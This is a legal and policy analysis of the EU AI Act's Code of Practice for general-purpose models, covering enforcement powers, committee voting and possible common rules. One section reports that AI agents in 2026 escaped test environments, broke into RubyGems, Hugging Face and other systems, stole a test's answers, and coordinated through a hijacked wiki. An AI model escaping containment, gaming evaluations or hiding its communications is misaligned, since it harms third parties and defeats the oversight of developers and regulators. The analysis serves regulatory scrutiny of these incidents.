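The change could also make it easier for a weak code to be found adequate. If most Board members thought the Code was too lenient, under the old wording they could have refused to join a positive assessment, denying the Commission the joint finding that the law required. Now they can only give a negative opinion, and the Commission can still find the Code adequate if it has reasons for disagreeing. Whether the amendment leads to stricter safeguards therefore depends mostly on the Commission.

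The Commission also needs enough staff to notice that a code has become inadequate. A new paragraph in Article 64 requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process. But the Omnibus also gives the Office more work, including supervising many AI systems built by the same companies as the underlying models. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that its new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could move from other work. These staff might not have time to read safety reports on the most capable models.

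The loss of approval matters most if the Code improves. Suppose a 2027 revision makes the Code much stricter and sets common limits on risk, and Google signs it but Meta does not. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission could have asked member states to approve the new version and give it general validity. If the strong reading of "general validity" was correct, Meta would have had to meet the same requirements as Google.

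The Commission can no longer do this. To impose the same requirements on Meta through common rules, it would first have to find the new Code inadequate, even though that Code would be stricter than the one the Commission accepted in 2025. If the new Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the Commission would have no legal basis for that finding.

Losing the approval power may matter little in practice, because the Commission had never used it and its legal effect was uncertain. But it was the only power in Article 56 that could have made a good code binding on everyone. Common specifications under Article 41 remain a possible alternative, though the Commission must first request harmonised standards.

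## August to December 2026: Enforcement begins and incidents test the Code

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had applied to model providers for a year. In the weeks before, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the Code, had disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own over many steps, for instance by writing and running programs.

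### The powers in Articles 91 to 93 and 101

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts | The documents were not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance with the general duties, require safeguards against a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For safeguards, an evaluation must first have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
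| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company can be fined for breaching its duties, refusing a corrective measure or supplying incomplete information, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes.

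The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators demand a model's parameters, its source code and access to the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried. When it appoints outside experts, it considers whether they had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months.

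The Commission imposes fines through a formal investigation, but it can use its other powers without opening one. If it has made a preliminary finding of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before the investigation starts. A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine.

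### How far the Code protects a signatory

The Code gives no immunity from any of these powers. Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but the year of lenient treatment for signatories ended when enforcement began.

The Code's remaining value to signatories is mostly as evidence. If the Commission accuses a signatory of testing a model badly, the company can show that it followed the Code's rules on testing. The Commission would find it awkward to reject this defence because it has already found that those rules cover Article 55. A signatory that broke the Code loses the defence, but the Commission would still have to show that the company had breached the Act.

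A provider can also settle a case by offering to reduce a systemic risk. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can make that offer legally binding on that provider alone, and it can reopen the closed case if the provider breaks the commitment.

### Staff and access to models

Before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen told the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's chairs had asked for 200 and 100, respectively. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people in late July. Five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, had warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

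Until August, access to models depended on companies' goodwill. The AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP that the Office would use its new powers to access Mythos if it needed to. The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 since then.

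The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may know about problems that a company has left out of its reports.

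### Agents that got out of their test environments

In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The registry stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Other OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed both cases in September, after outside researchers uncovered them.

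In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and stole the answers to the test they were taking. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had guessed its way into three companies' systems. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that models from Meta, which has not signed the Code, were also involved in hacking incidents.

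EU officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to a wire report carried by Euronext. Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", so the Parliament apparently was not told in advance.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had formally reported the Hugging Face breach but not the RubyGems incident. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had received a report but would not give its date, whereas Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it.

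### The Commission's questions

The Commission sent its first formal requests in August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The panel held a special meeting that day on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission.

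OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

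On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Whether testing is exempt

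The companies may not have broken the Act, because the incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, reprinted in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. On a strict reading, the duties in Article 55 did not apply to that model.

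Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on a market. In his view, experts have not yet agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers on a model before release.

The Commission told Soares that the duties cover a model's whole life, including its training. Article 55 supports this because it mentions risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. A company could reply that it has no such duties for a model it never releases.

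The Commission may not need to win that argument. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which developers were already ranking on a coding leaderboard that month. Under the Commission's guidelines, an internal version would count as part of a released model if both came from the same large pre-training run. Article 2(8) also does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act, although that phrase fits a planned trial better than an escape.

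Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is probably the Commission's best argument if the model, or one sharing its pre-training run, was already on the market. The argument is much weaker for an entirely separate research model, and a court might have to settle the question.

Timing is another obstacle, because the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents took place before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August, although the duties already applied. A company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that ended in July. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued into August, such as a missing report, or over misleading answers to its formal questions.

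### Breaches of the Code and gaps in it

If OpenAI broke the Code, it most likely did so in its reporting and follow-up. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. The damage at RubyGems looks serious, but OpenAI said it could not confirm claims that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incidents" narrowly, and notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be.

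Signatories have also committed to reassess risks after a serious incident. The Hugging Face breach came two months after the RubyGems incident. If OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents had got into the RubyGems registry but kept testing with the same containment, that would be a worse violation of the Code than a late report. The date they found out does not appear to be public, but the Commission can now demand it from OpenAI.

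The wiki incident points to a gap in the Code's reporting rules. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the reporting deadlines clearly applied, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes. The Code requires data on near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident, but a regulator concerned about loss of control would want to know about agents that spent two months passing messages on someone else's website.

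The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, not OpenAI's own systems or the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that in practice companies still decide how, when and what to report.

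Part of this gap may lie in the Act. Article 55 requires companies to report only serious incidents. If the wiki takeover was not serious in the legal sense, the Code can leave out such cases and still cover the reporting duty. The Commission could not then find the Code inadequate for omitting them, and common rules could not add a duty to report them. But the Commission could argue that no company can assess and mitigate loss of control, as Article 55 also requires, without tracking near misses.

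The escapes are harder to classify. The Code requires providers to assess the risk of loss of control but sets no common standard for how secure a test environment must be. It also requires testers to elicit a model's abilities as fully as someone misusing it could. For hacking, that means giving a capable model tools and a task that calls for them, so thorough testing needs strong containment.

A rule that such tests must run on machines with no outside connection might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, even though no code could have exposed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used to reach the internet. The Code could contain such a rule, so a stricter version could have prevented nearly all of the harm at companies that signed it. It could not have directly prevented the incidents involving Meta's models.

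### Interpreting the Code more strictly

The first full review of the Code is not due until 2027, but the AI Office is meanwhile narrowing companies' discretion by telling them how it interprets the existing text. It does some of this in the Signatory Taskforce, which met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company proceed with more capable models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

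If each company could relax its safeguards to match its least careful competitor, that competitor would in effect set the minimum standard for the industry. At the same meeting, the Office explained how usage data from a released model could improve the company's risk assessment. It also covered the copyright chapter's requirement that signatories tell rights holders about their web crawlers.

In October 2026, the European Commission published a study of risk responsibilities that interprets the Code from its wording, context and purpose. The study also covers the staff, money, information and computing power that the people in charge of risk should have. A company would struggle to defend appointing a head of risk with only two assistants and no access to test results.

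The study and the Taskforce's discussions are not binding, but they are quicker than a revision of the Code, and signatories cannot avoid them by declining to sign a new version. The AI Office could give its interpretations more weight by issuing them as formal guidance on the safety chapter.

### Calls for enforcement

After the incidents, most public demands were to enforce the existing rules. In the November open letter to the European Council, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to make sure the Commission fully enforces the Act and the Code. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

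The letter's supporters also want independent verification of what companies report, including their computation use and their models' test results. They back a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body proposed by Canada. As Uuk summarises it, the letter contains no call to revise the Code or find it inadequate, and no prominent call to do so appears to have followed the incidents.

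The Commission sees no need for new rules either. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Benifei agreed that the legal powers exist but told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and expertise to use them.

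Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab proposed checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code. He also wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its provider fixes a safety problem. Without finding the Code inadequate, the Commission could impose that restriction on one company under Article 93 after an evaluation, or recommend it to all signatories in guidance.

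## What would follow if the Commission now found the Code inadequate

Suppose that in December 2026 the Commission reopens its assessment of the Safety and Security chapter. Its staff compare companies' reports and find that two signatories got similar results when testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. One added strong safeguards before release, while the other, which had set its danger tier higher, released its model with few changes. Both followed the Code. The Commission concludes that the chapter does not cover the duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks, because it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

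There is no public sign that the Commission plans to find the Code inadequate, and this scenario assumes that its power to adopt common rules did not lapse in August 2025. The Commission would have to explain why it had changed its mind, because it accepted the same text 16 months earlier. EU courts expect fuller reasons from an institution that departs from its own earlier position. The Commission's best reason would be evidence that did not exist in 2025, such as the two companies' reports.

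### From a finding to binding rules

The AI Board would give its opinion first. Under the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Board has one representative per member state, and the AI Office attends its meetings without voting. The Commission could depart from the Board's opinion but would be unwise to ignore it, because the same 27 governments would later vote on the common rules. If 20 of them thought the chapter was adequate, the Commission would have little reason to start drafting those rules.

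The Commission would then publish its assessment. A negative finding would need more evidence and legal work than the Commission's two positive findings, each of which took less than a month.

Drafting the common rules would probably take longest. The Commission could reuse much of the Code, but for at least four kinds of risk it would have to write common limits that the Code's drafters had left companies to set. It normally publishes important draft implementing acts for four weeks of public comment, and did so 73 times in 2023, according to the European Commission's *On the working of committees in 2023* (2024).

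A committee of member states would then vote under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which governs how member states control the Commission's implementing acts. The durations below are estimates, except for the legal limits.

| Step | Limits in law or practice | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, Board's opinion and published finding | None | 2 months | 5 months |
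| Drafting the common rules | None | 4 months | 9 months |
| Public comments and revision | Four weeks for comments | 2 months | 3 months |
| Committee vote | Normally at least 14 days' notice | 1 month | 3 months |
| Appeal committee, if needed | Referral within one month, opinion within two more | None | 3 months |
| Adoption and publication | None | 1 month | 1 month |
| Time for companies to adapt | None | 3 months | 12 months |
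| Total | | 13 months | 36 months |

Common rules would therefore start to apply between January 2028 and December 2029. The Commission could save a few months by drafting them while it assessed the Code, provided it adopted them only after the finding.

The Commission could not skip the committee vote, even in an emergency. Regulation 182/2011 has a fast track that lets an act apply at once, normally for up to six months, and go to the committee afterwards. But this is available only if the parent law provides for it. Article 98 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 98 Committee Procedure*, refers only to the ordinary procedure.

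A company would have about two months after publication to ask the EU's General Court to annul the rules. Such cases typically take a year and a half to two years, and an appeal to the Court of Justice can add a year or more. Even on the fast timetable, a final ruling might not come until 2030 or 2031. The rules would apply in the meantime unless a judge suspended them, and a company seeking suspension would have to show serious and irreparable harm. Judges rarely accept the cost of compliance as such harm.

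A company might also challenge the finding itself. The positive Opinion of August 2025 was not binding, but a negative one would remove a recognised way of showing compliance, so a court might treat it as a decision with legal effects.

### What signatories would have to prove in the meantime

Article 56(9) refers to "a code of practice" being inadequate and does not mention chapters. A company could argue that the Commission must accept or reject the Code as a whole, particularly because it issued a single Opinion on all three chapters.

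The Commission would have the better argument if it rejected only one chapter. It published the chapters as separate documents and already lets companies sign them separately, as xAI did. The safety chapter deals with Article 55 and the other two with Article 53, so the Commission can assess one without the others. Rejecting the whole Code over the safety chapter would also needlessly disrupt the copyright and transparency commitments.

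Once the finding took effect, signatories could no longer rely on the safety chapter, because the EU's Omnibus allows this only with a positive assessment. Google and OpenAI, like Meta, would have to show alternative adequate means of complying with their safety duties.

Article 55 would not change, so a model that complied with it before the finding would still comply. A signatory could still send the AI Office the same framework and test results. But it could no longer defend its limit on acceptable risk by saying it had followed a procedure the Commission had endorsed. It would have to show that the limit itself was low enough, for example by estimating how many more people could carry out an attack with the model's help, or by comparing its limit with those of other companies. The AI Office's small safety unit would have to judge each case separately while also drafting the common rules.

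During this period, the finding could lower the industry's minimum safeguards for a year or more, even though it was meant to raise them. A signatory that disliked outside testing could stop doing it and argue that its own tests were adequate. The Commission would then have to prove a breach of Article 55, whereas before it could have pointed to a broken commitment.

The Commission could limit this damage by rejecting only the commitment on accepting risk, which would leave the chapter's other nine commitments in place. Article 56 does not mention such a narrow finding, but the reasons for treating one chapter separately also apply to a single commitment. The Commission could also delay when the finding takes effect, or promise to treat companies that keep to the whole chapter as acting in good faith.

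The finding would also help companies already under scrutiny. If the Commission later accused OpenAI or Anthropic of accepting too much risk in 2026, either could reply that the Commission had blamed the Code. That would make it harder for the Commission to show the intent or negligence needed for a fine.

### How governments would vote

A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. To approve a draft, the committee needs the same qualified majority as the Council: at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstentions do not count as votes in favour.

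Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for AI models in 2023. On 2025 figures, they have about 18.6%, 15.2% and 13.1% of the EU's population. If all three opposed the draft, they would represent 46.9% of the population, well over the 35% needed to deny it a majority. But a blocking minority must include at least four countries, so they would need one more. Even Malta, with about 0.1% of the population, would be enough.

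Even then, these four countries would only have prevented a positive opinion, without stopping the common rules. The result would have been "no opinion", which usually leaves the decision to the Commission.

| Result in the committee | Example | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion | 15 countries with 65% of the population in favour | It must adopt the rules |
| No opinion, with fewer than 14 countries against | Germany, France, Italy and Malta against | It may adopt the rules, unless they concern human health or safety |
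| No opinion, with at least 14 countries against | The 14 smallest countries against | It must amend the draft or go to the appeal committee |
| Negative opinion | 15 countries with 65% of the population against | It must amend the draft or go to the appeal committee |

To reject a draft, opponents need a qualified majority of their own. If Spain and Poland joined Germany, France and Italy, the five would have 65.9% of the EU's population but would still need ten more countries. Any 13 countries could prevent a rejection by supporting the draft or abstaining, even the 13 smallest, which together have about 10% of the population.

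The exception for health and safety could well apply. If the committee gives no opinion, the Commission cannot adopt an act that concerns "the protection of the health or safety of humans". The systemic risks in the Act include risks to public health and safety, and rules on keeping models from helping with biological weapons plainly concern human safety. The Commission could answer that the AI Act is an internal market law and that the exception is meant for products such as food and pesticides, but the wording of the exception would support the opponents.

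If the exception applied, the Commission could take the draft to the appeal committee, where governments vote again by the same majorities. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), accompanying its report on committees in 2024, confirms that the Commission may adopt the act if the appeal committee also gives no opinion. The exception would therefore delay the act by up to three months but would not give a minority of governments a veto.

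The Commission has often adopted the draft in such cases. In 2023 the appeal committee gave no opinion on any of the 22 drafts it considered, and the Commission adopted them all. In 2018, according to a summary reproduced by Parltrack, a website that follows EU lawmaking, the appeal committee gave no opinion on 12 drafts and the Commission adopted 11. Committees very rarely reject a draft outright. The Commission counted 2,039 opinions across all committees in 2023, of which 31 were "no opinion" and one was negative.

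These figures probably overstate how willing the Commission would be to adopt common rules against strong opposition. Of the 22 drafts in 2023, 21 came from its health and food safety department, which handles product authorisations. The law can oblige the Commission to decide on these even if governments are split. The Commission has said it finds this uncomfortable in politically sensitive areas, and it has been trying to change the procedure since 2017. Nothing obliges the Commission to adopt common rules for AI models, so it could drop a draft that divided governments.

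Governments can also weaken a draft without rejecting it. Members may propose amendments until the committee gives its opinion, and the chair must look for solutions with "the widest possible support". A public register shows the drafts and the overall result, but not necessarily how each country voted. The Commission refused to release individual votes in one case, and appealed when the General Court annulled that refusal in 2023. A government could therefore ask for a looser limit on risk without having to defend its position in public.

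The European Parliament has no vote on the draft, but both it and the Council can tell the Commission that the draft goes beyond what the parent law allows. The Commission must then review the draft and announce whether it will keep, change or withdraw it. The Parliament raised this objection eight times in 2023, always on health and food safety. It could not use this procedure to demand stricter rules.

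### What common rules could contain

The Commission would impose common rules through an implementing act, which under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can only specify what the law already requires.

The Court of Justice restated the limits on implementing acts in 2023, in a case brought by Fenix International, which runs the subscription site OnlyFans. According to the European Commission's summary of the judgment, an implementing act must respect the law's general aims and be necessary or appropriate for applying the law uniformly. It may not amend or supplement the law, even in its non-essential elements.

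An implementing act can be detailed and expensive to follow and still stay within these limits. Fenix challenged a VAT rule that presumes the seller is the platform, not the people who use it to sell content. The rule made Fenix liable for tax on everything subscribers paid, not only on its own 20% commission. The Court upheld the rule because the rule specified how an existing provision applied to platforms.

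The Court is less tolerant when an implementing measure involves a political choice. In 2012 it annulled EU rules on patrolling sea borders, partly because decisions about border guards' powers over people belonged to the legislature.

Applied to Article 55, these limits might work out as follows:

| Possible rule | Link to the Act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents | Companies must report "without undue delay" | Lawful |
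| A list of attackers every company must be able to resist | Cybersecurity must be "adequate" | Lawful |
| Common danger thresholds that trigger specified safeguards | Companies must mitigate risks, with measures proportionate to severity and probability | Probably lawful |
| Outside testing when a company lacks the expertise | Evaluations must reflect the state of the art | Probably lawful |
| Outside testing of every model | The same duty, but a recital allows internal testing | Doubtful |
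| A maximum yearly probability of catastrophe | Companies must mitigate risks | Doubtful |
| Reports on near misses | The reporting duty covers only serious incidents | Doubtful |
| Publication of full safety reports | None, and Article 55(3) protects confidential information | Unlawful |
| A lower computing threshold for systemic risk | Article 51(3) requires a delegated act | Unlawful |
| A licence before release | None | Unlawful |

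Common danger thresholds would address the problem in the scenario most directly. If a model lets people with basic training complete most steps towards making a dangerous virus, a rule might require its provider to restrict those abilities to vetted users and protect the model against theft by a well-funded group. Article 56(9) allows common rules on the issues in Article 56(2), which include the "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing systemic risks. A company would still argue that the legislators deliberately left such limits open, but the Commission could reply that it cannot uniformly apply a duty to mitigate if every company decides for itself what counts as enough.

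The argument is weaker for a limit expressed as a probability, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model causes a mass-casualty attack. Deciding how much danger the public should accept looks like a political choice. Nobody can yet measure such small probabilities reliably, so a court might also find the limit arbitrary. A threshold based on what a model can do in a test would be much easier to defend.

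Article 43 of the Act requires an independent body to assess some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Companies could argue that the legislators would have written a similar requirement into Article 55 if they had wanted outside testing there. The Commission could reply that the state of the art changes and now includes outside testing for the most capable models. It would be safer for the Commission to require outside testers only where a model comes close to a danger threshold, or where a company cannot show that its own staff have the necessary skills.

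The Act currently lets companies release a model without waiting for approval. Only the Parliament and the Council could introduce a licence requirement, by amending the Act.

Article 55(2) poses a further difficulty because it lets a provider demonstrate compliance by alternative adequate means. An implementing act cannot remove an option the Act itself gives. A company might therefore argue that it could ignore the common rules and present its own approach, as it can with the Code.

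The Commission would answer that Article 55(2) lets a company choose how to prove that it complies but not how much it has to do. This is the more sensible reading, because otherwise common rules would be as optional as the Code they replaced. The Commission could reduce the risk of losing by writing rules that require a result and accept any method that achieves it. For example, it could require a model's safeguards to withstand attempts by skilled outsiders to get past them for a set number of hours, without specifying how the safeguards should work.

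### How the Commission has used similar powers

The Commission has used comparable powers mostly where the law required it to. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, requires companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, wording about as open as Article 55's. It required the Commission to specify those measures for cloud services, data centres and some other digital businesses by 17 October 2024. The Commission published a draft that June and adopted binding rules on the day of the deadline, less than four months later. This is the closest precedent for common rules. But NIS2 had already listed the areas the measures had to cover, and the Commission could draw on well-established security standards, while no equivalent standards exist for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous.

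For medical devices, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are detailed technical requirements for cases where standards are missing or not good enough. Since the current laws passed in 2017, it has adopted at least three sets, covering the reuse of single-use devices, products such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers, and high-risk laboratory tests. The laboratory specifications include numerical performance requirements for HIV tests, so fixed thresholds are not unusual in an implementing act. The medical device law itself called for the other two sets, yet the one on contact lenses and fillers appeared in December 2022, more than five years after the law passed.

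By contrast, the GDPR allows but does not require the Commission to give a code of conduct general validity. The Commission does not appear to have done so in the more than eight years the GDPR has applied, and it never used the AI Act's own approval power either.

The power to adopt common rules for AI models is also optional. A few cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that the Commission uses such powers when it has a deadline and does not use them when a voluntary code is available. The Parliament and the Council could make common rules much more likely by replacing "may" with "shall" and adding a deadline.

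### Would common rules raise the floor?

The best argument for common rules is that they would bind companies that have refused to sign the Code. Meta and the Chinese developers on the EU market would have to apply the same danger thresholds as Anthropic and Google. No company could withdraw from the rules, decline to sign a stricter version, or copy the Code's procedure but set its own limit very high. Careful companies would also worry less about losing customers to a competitor that spends less on safety.

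Enforcement would also become simpler. At present the Commission has to show that a company's whole approach fails to mitigate a risk, which can lead to a long argument about what "mitigate" means. With a common threshold, it would have to show only that the model crossed it and that the required safeguards were missing, so a small safety unit could handle more cases.

The first argument against finding the Code inadequate now is that, on the estimates above, the rules would not apply until 2028 or 2029, after companies had released several more generations of models. Until then, the finding might weaken signatories' safeguards. But companies would know the likely content of the rules from the published draft, and some would start to adapt before they had to.

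The rules could also turn out weaker than the Code because, unlike the Code, they cannot go further than the Act. To be safe in court, the Commission might drop the provisions on outside testing, near misses and companies' internal culture. Governments might then get the danger thresholds loosened in exchange for their votes. Google and Anthropic might be free to do less than they do now, although Meta would have to do more.

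Pressure from the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, would make this more likely. The US government would find it difficult to get a draft rejected, because it would have to persuade a large majority of EU governments. It could more easily persuade the Commission not to propose one, since Article 56(9) leaves that decision to the Commission. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so it might decide to avoid a dispute over tariffs by not proposing common rules, and it would not have to explain why it never had.

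Critics could also say that fixed rules would soon be out of date. A test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones in 2027 may be useless by 2029, and the Commission would need another committee vote to replace it. This seems less serious than delay or dilution, because the Commission could put the danger thresholds in the binding rules and leave the tests to guidance, which it can update without a vote. A threshold defined by what a person can do with a model's help would last longer than one defined by a score on a particular test.

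### Revising the Code or acting against one company

Under Article 56(8), the AI Office can encourage and help with a revision of the Code at any time. The first version took just over 11 months from the call for participants to publication. Revising only the commitment on accepting risk might take six to nine months, followed by about a month for the Commission's assessment. Signatories could keep relying on the present chapter during the revision, so their commitments would retain their legal value throughout. The Board would give an opinion, but member states would not vote.

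A revised Code could also contain measures that common rules could not, such as outside testing of every new flagship model or regular reports on near misses. But companies can refuse to sign it, and the Commission could not require Meta to match it.

The Commission could combine the two approaches by telling signatories that it would find the chapter inadequate unless a revised version with common danger thresholds was ready by the end of 2027. The threat would work best on companies that expected common rules to be strict. A company that expected governments to weaken the rules, or a court to annul them, might prefer to risk having them imposed. The Commission could make the threat more credible by first publishing draft rules to show companies what they would face if the revision failed.

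Action against a single company could be faster than imposing common rules. If the Commission evaluated a model and found a serious systemic risk, Article 93 would let it require safeguards without a committee vote and without rejecting the Code. It could do this to non-signatories such as Meta as easily as to signatories. The safeguards could also be much stricter than a general rule, because they would respond to the dangers of one particular model.

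An enforcement decision would bind only the company concerned, but others would study it. If the Commission decided that a company had breached Article 55 by setting its danger tier too high, and the Court of Justice agreed, the Court's interpretation of the duty to mitigate would apply to every provider, whether or not it had signed the Code. That would raise the minimum standard without common rules, but it could take until 2030 or later. A company that feared such a ruling could avoid it by offering commitments to the Commission, and competitors would then learn much less about what the law requires.

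Common specifications under Article 41 would let the Commission make a good code count for companies that had not signed it, without first declaring the code inadequate. The Commission would have to request a harmonised standard first. It could write the specifications itself only if the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something that did not comply with the request, and if it expected no standard within a reasonable time. Governments would vote on the specifications by the same procedure as on common rules.

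A company that followed the specifications would get a presumption of conformity. Any other company would have to justify that its own technical solutions met the duties "to a level at least equivalent thereto". This test is clearer than the "alternative adequate means" test that Meta now has to meet, because it sets the level a company must reach.

The Commission may already have a duty to take the first step, which is to request standards. Article 40(2) required it to do so "without undue delay", including, "as applicable", for the duties of model providers. That sentence may no longer be in force, because Osborne Clarke could not tell whether the Omnibus replaced the whole paragraph or only the first part. Either way, the Commission could make the request in early 2027 with an 18-month deadline. If the standards bodies missed that deadline, as they did with high-risk systems, the Commission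 could turn a revised and tested safety chapter into common specifications in 2029.
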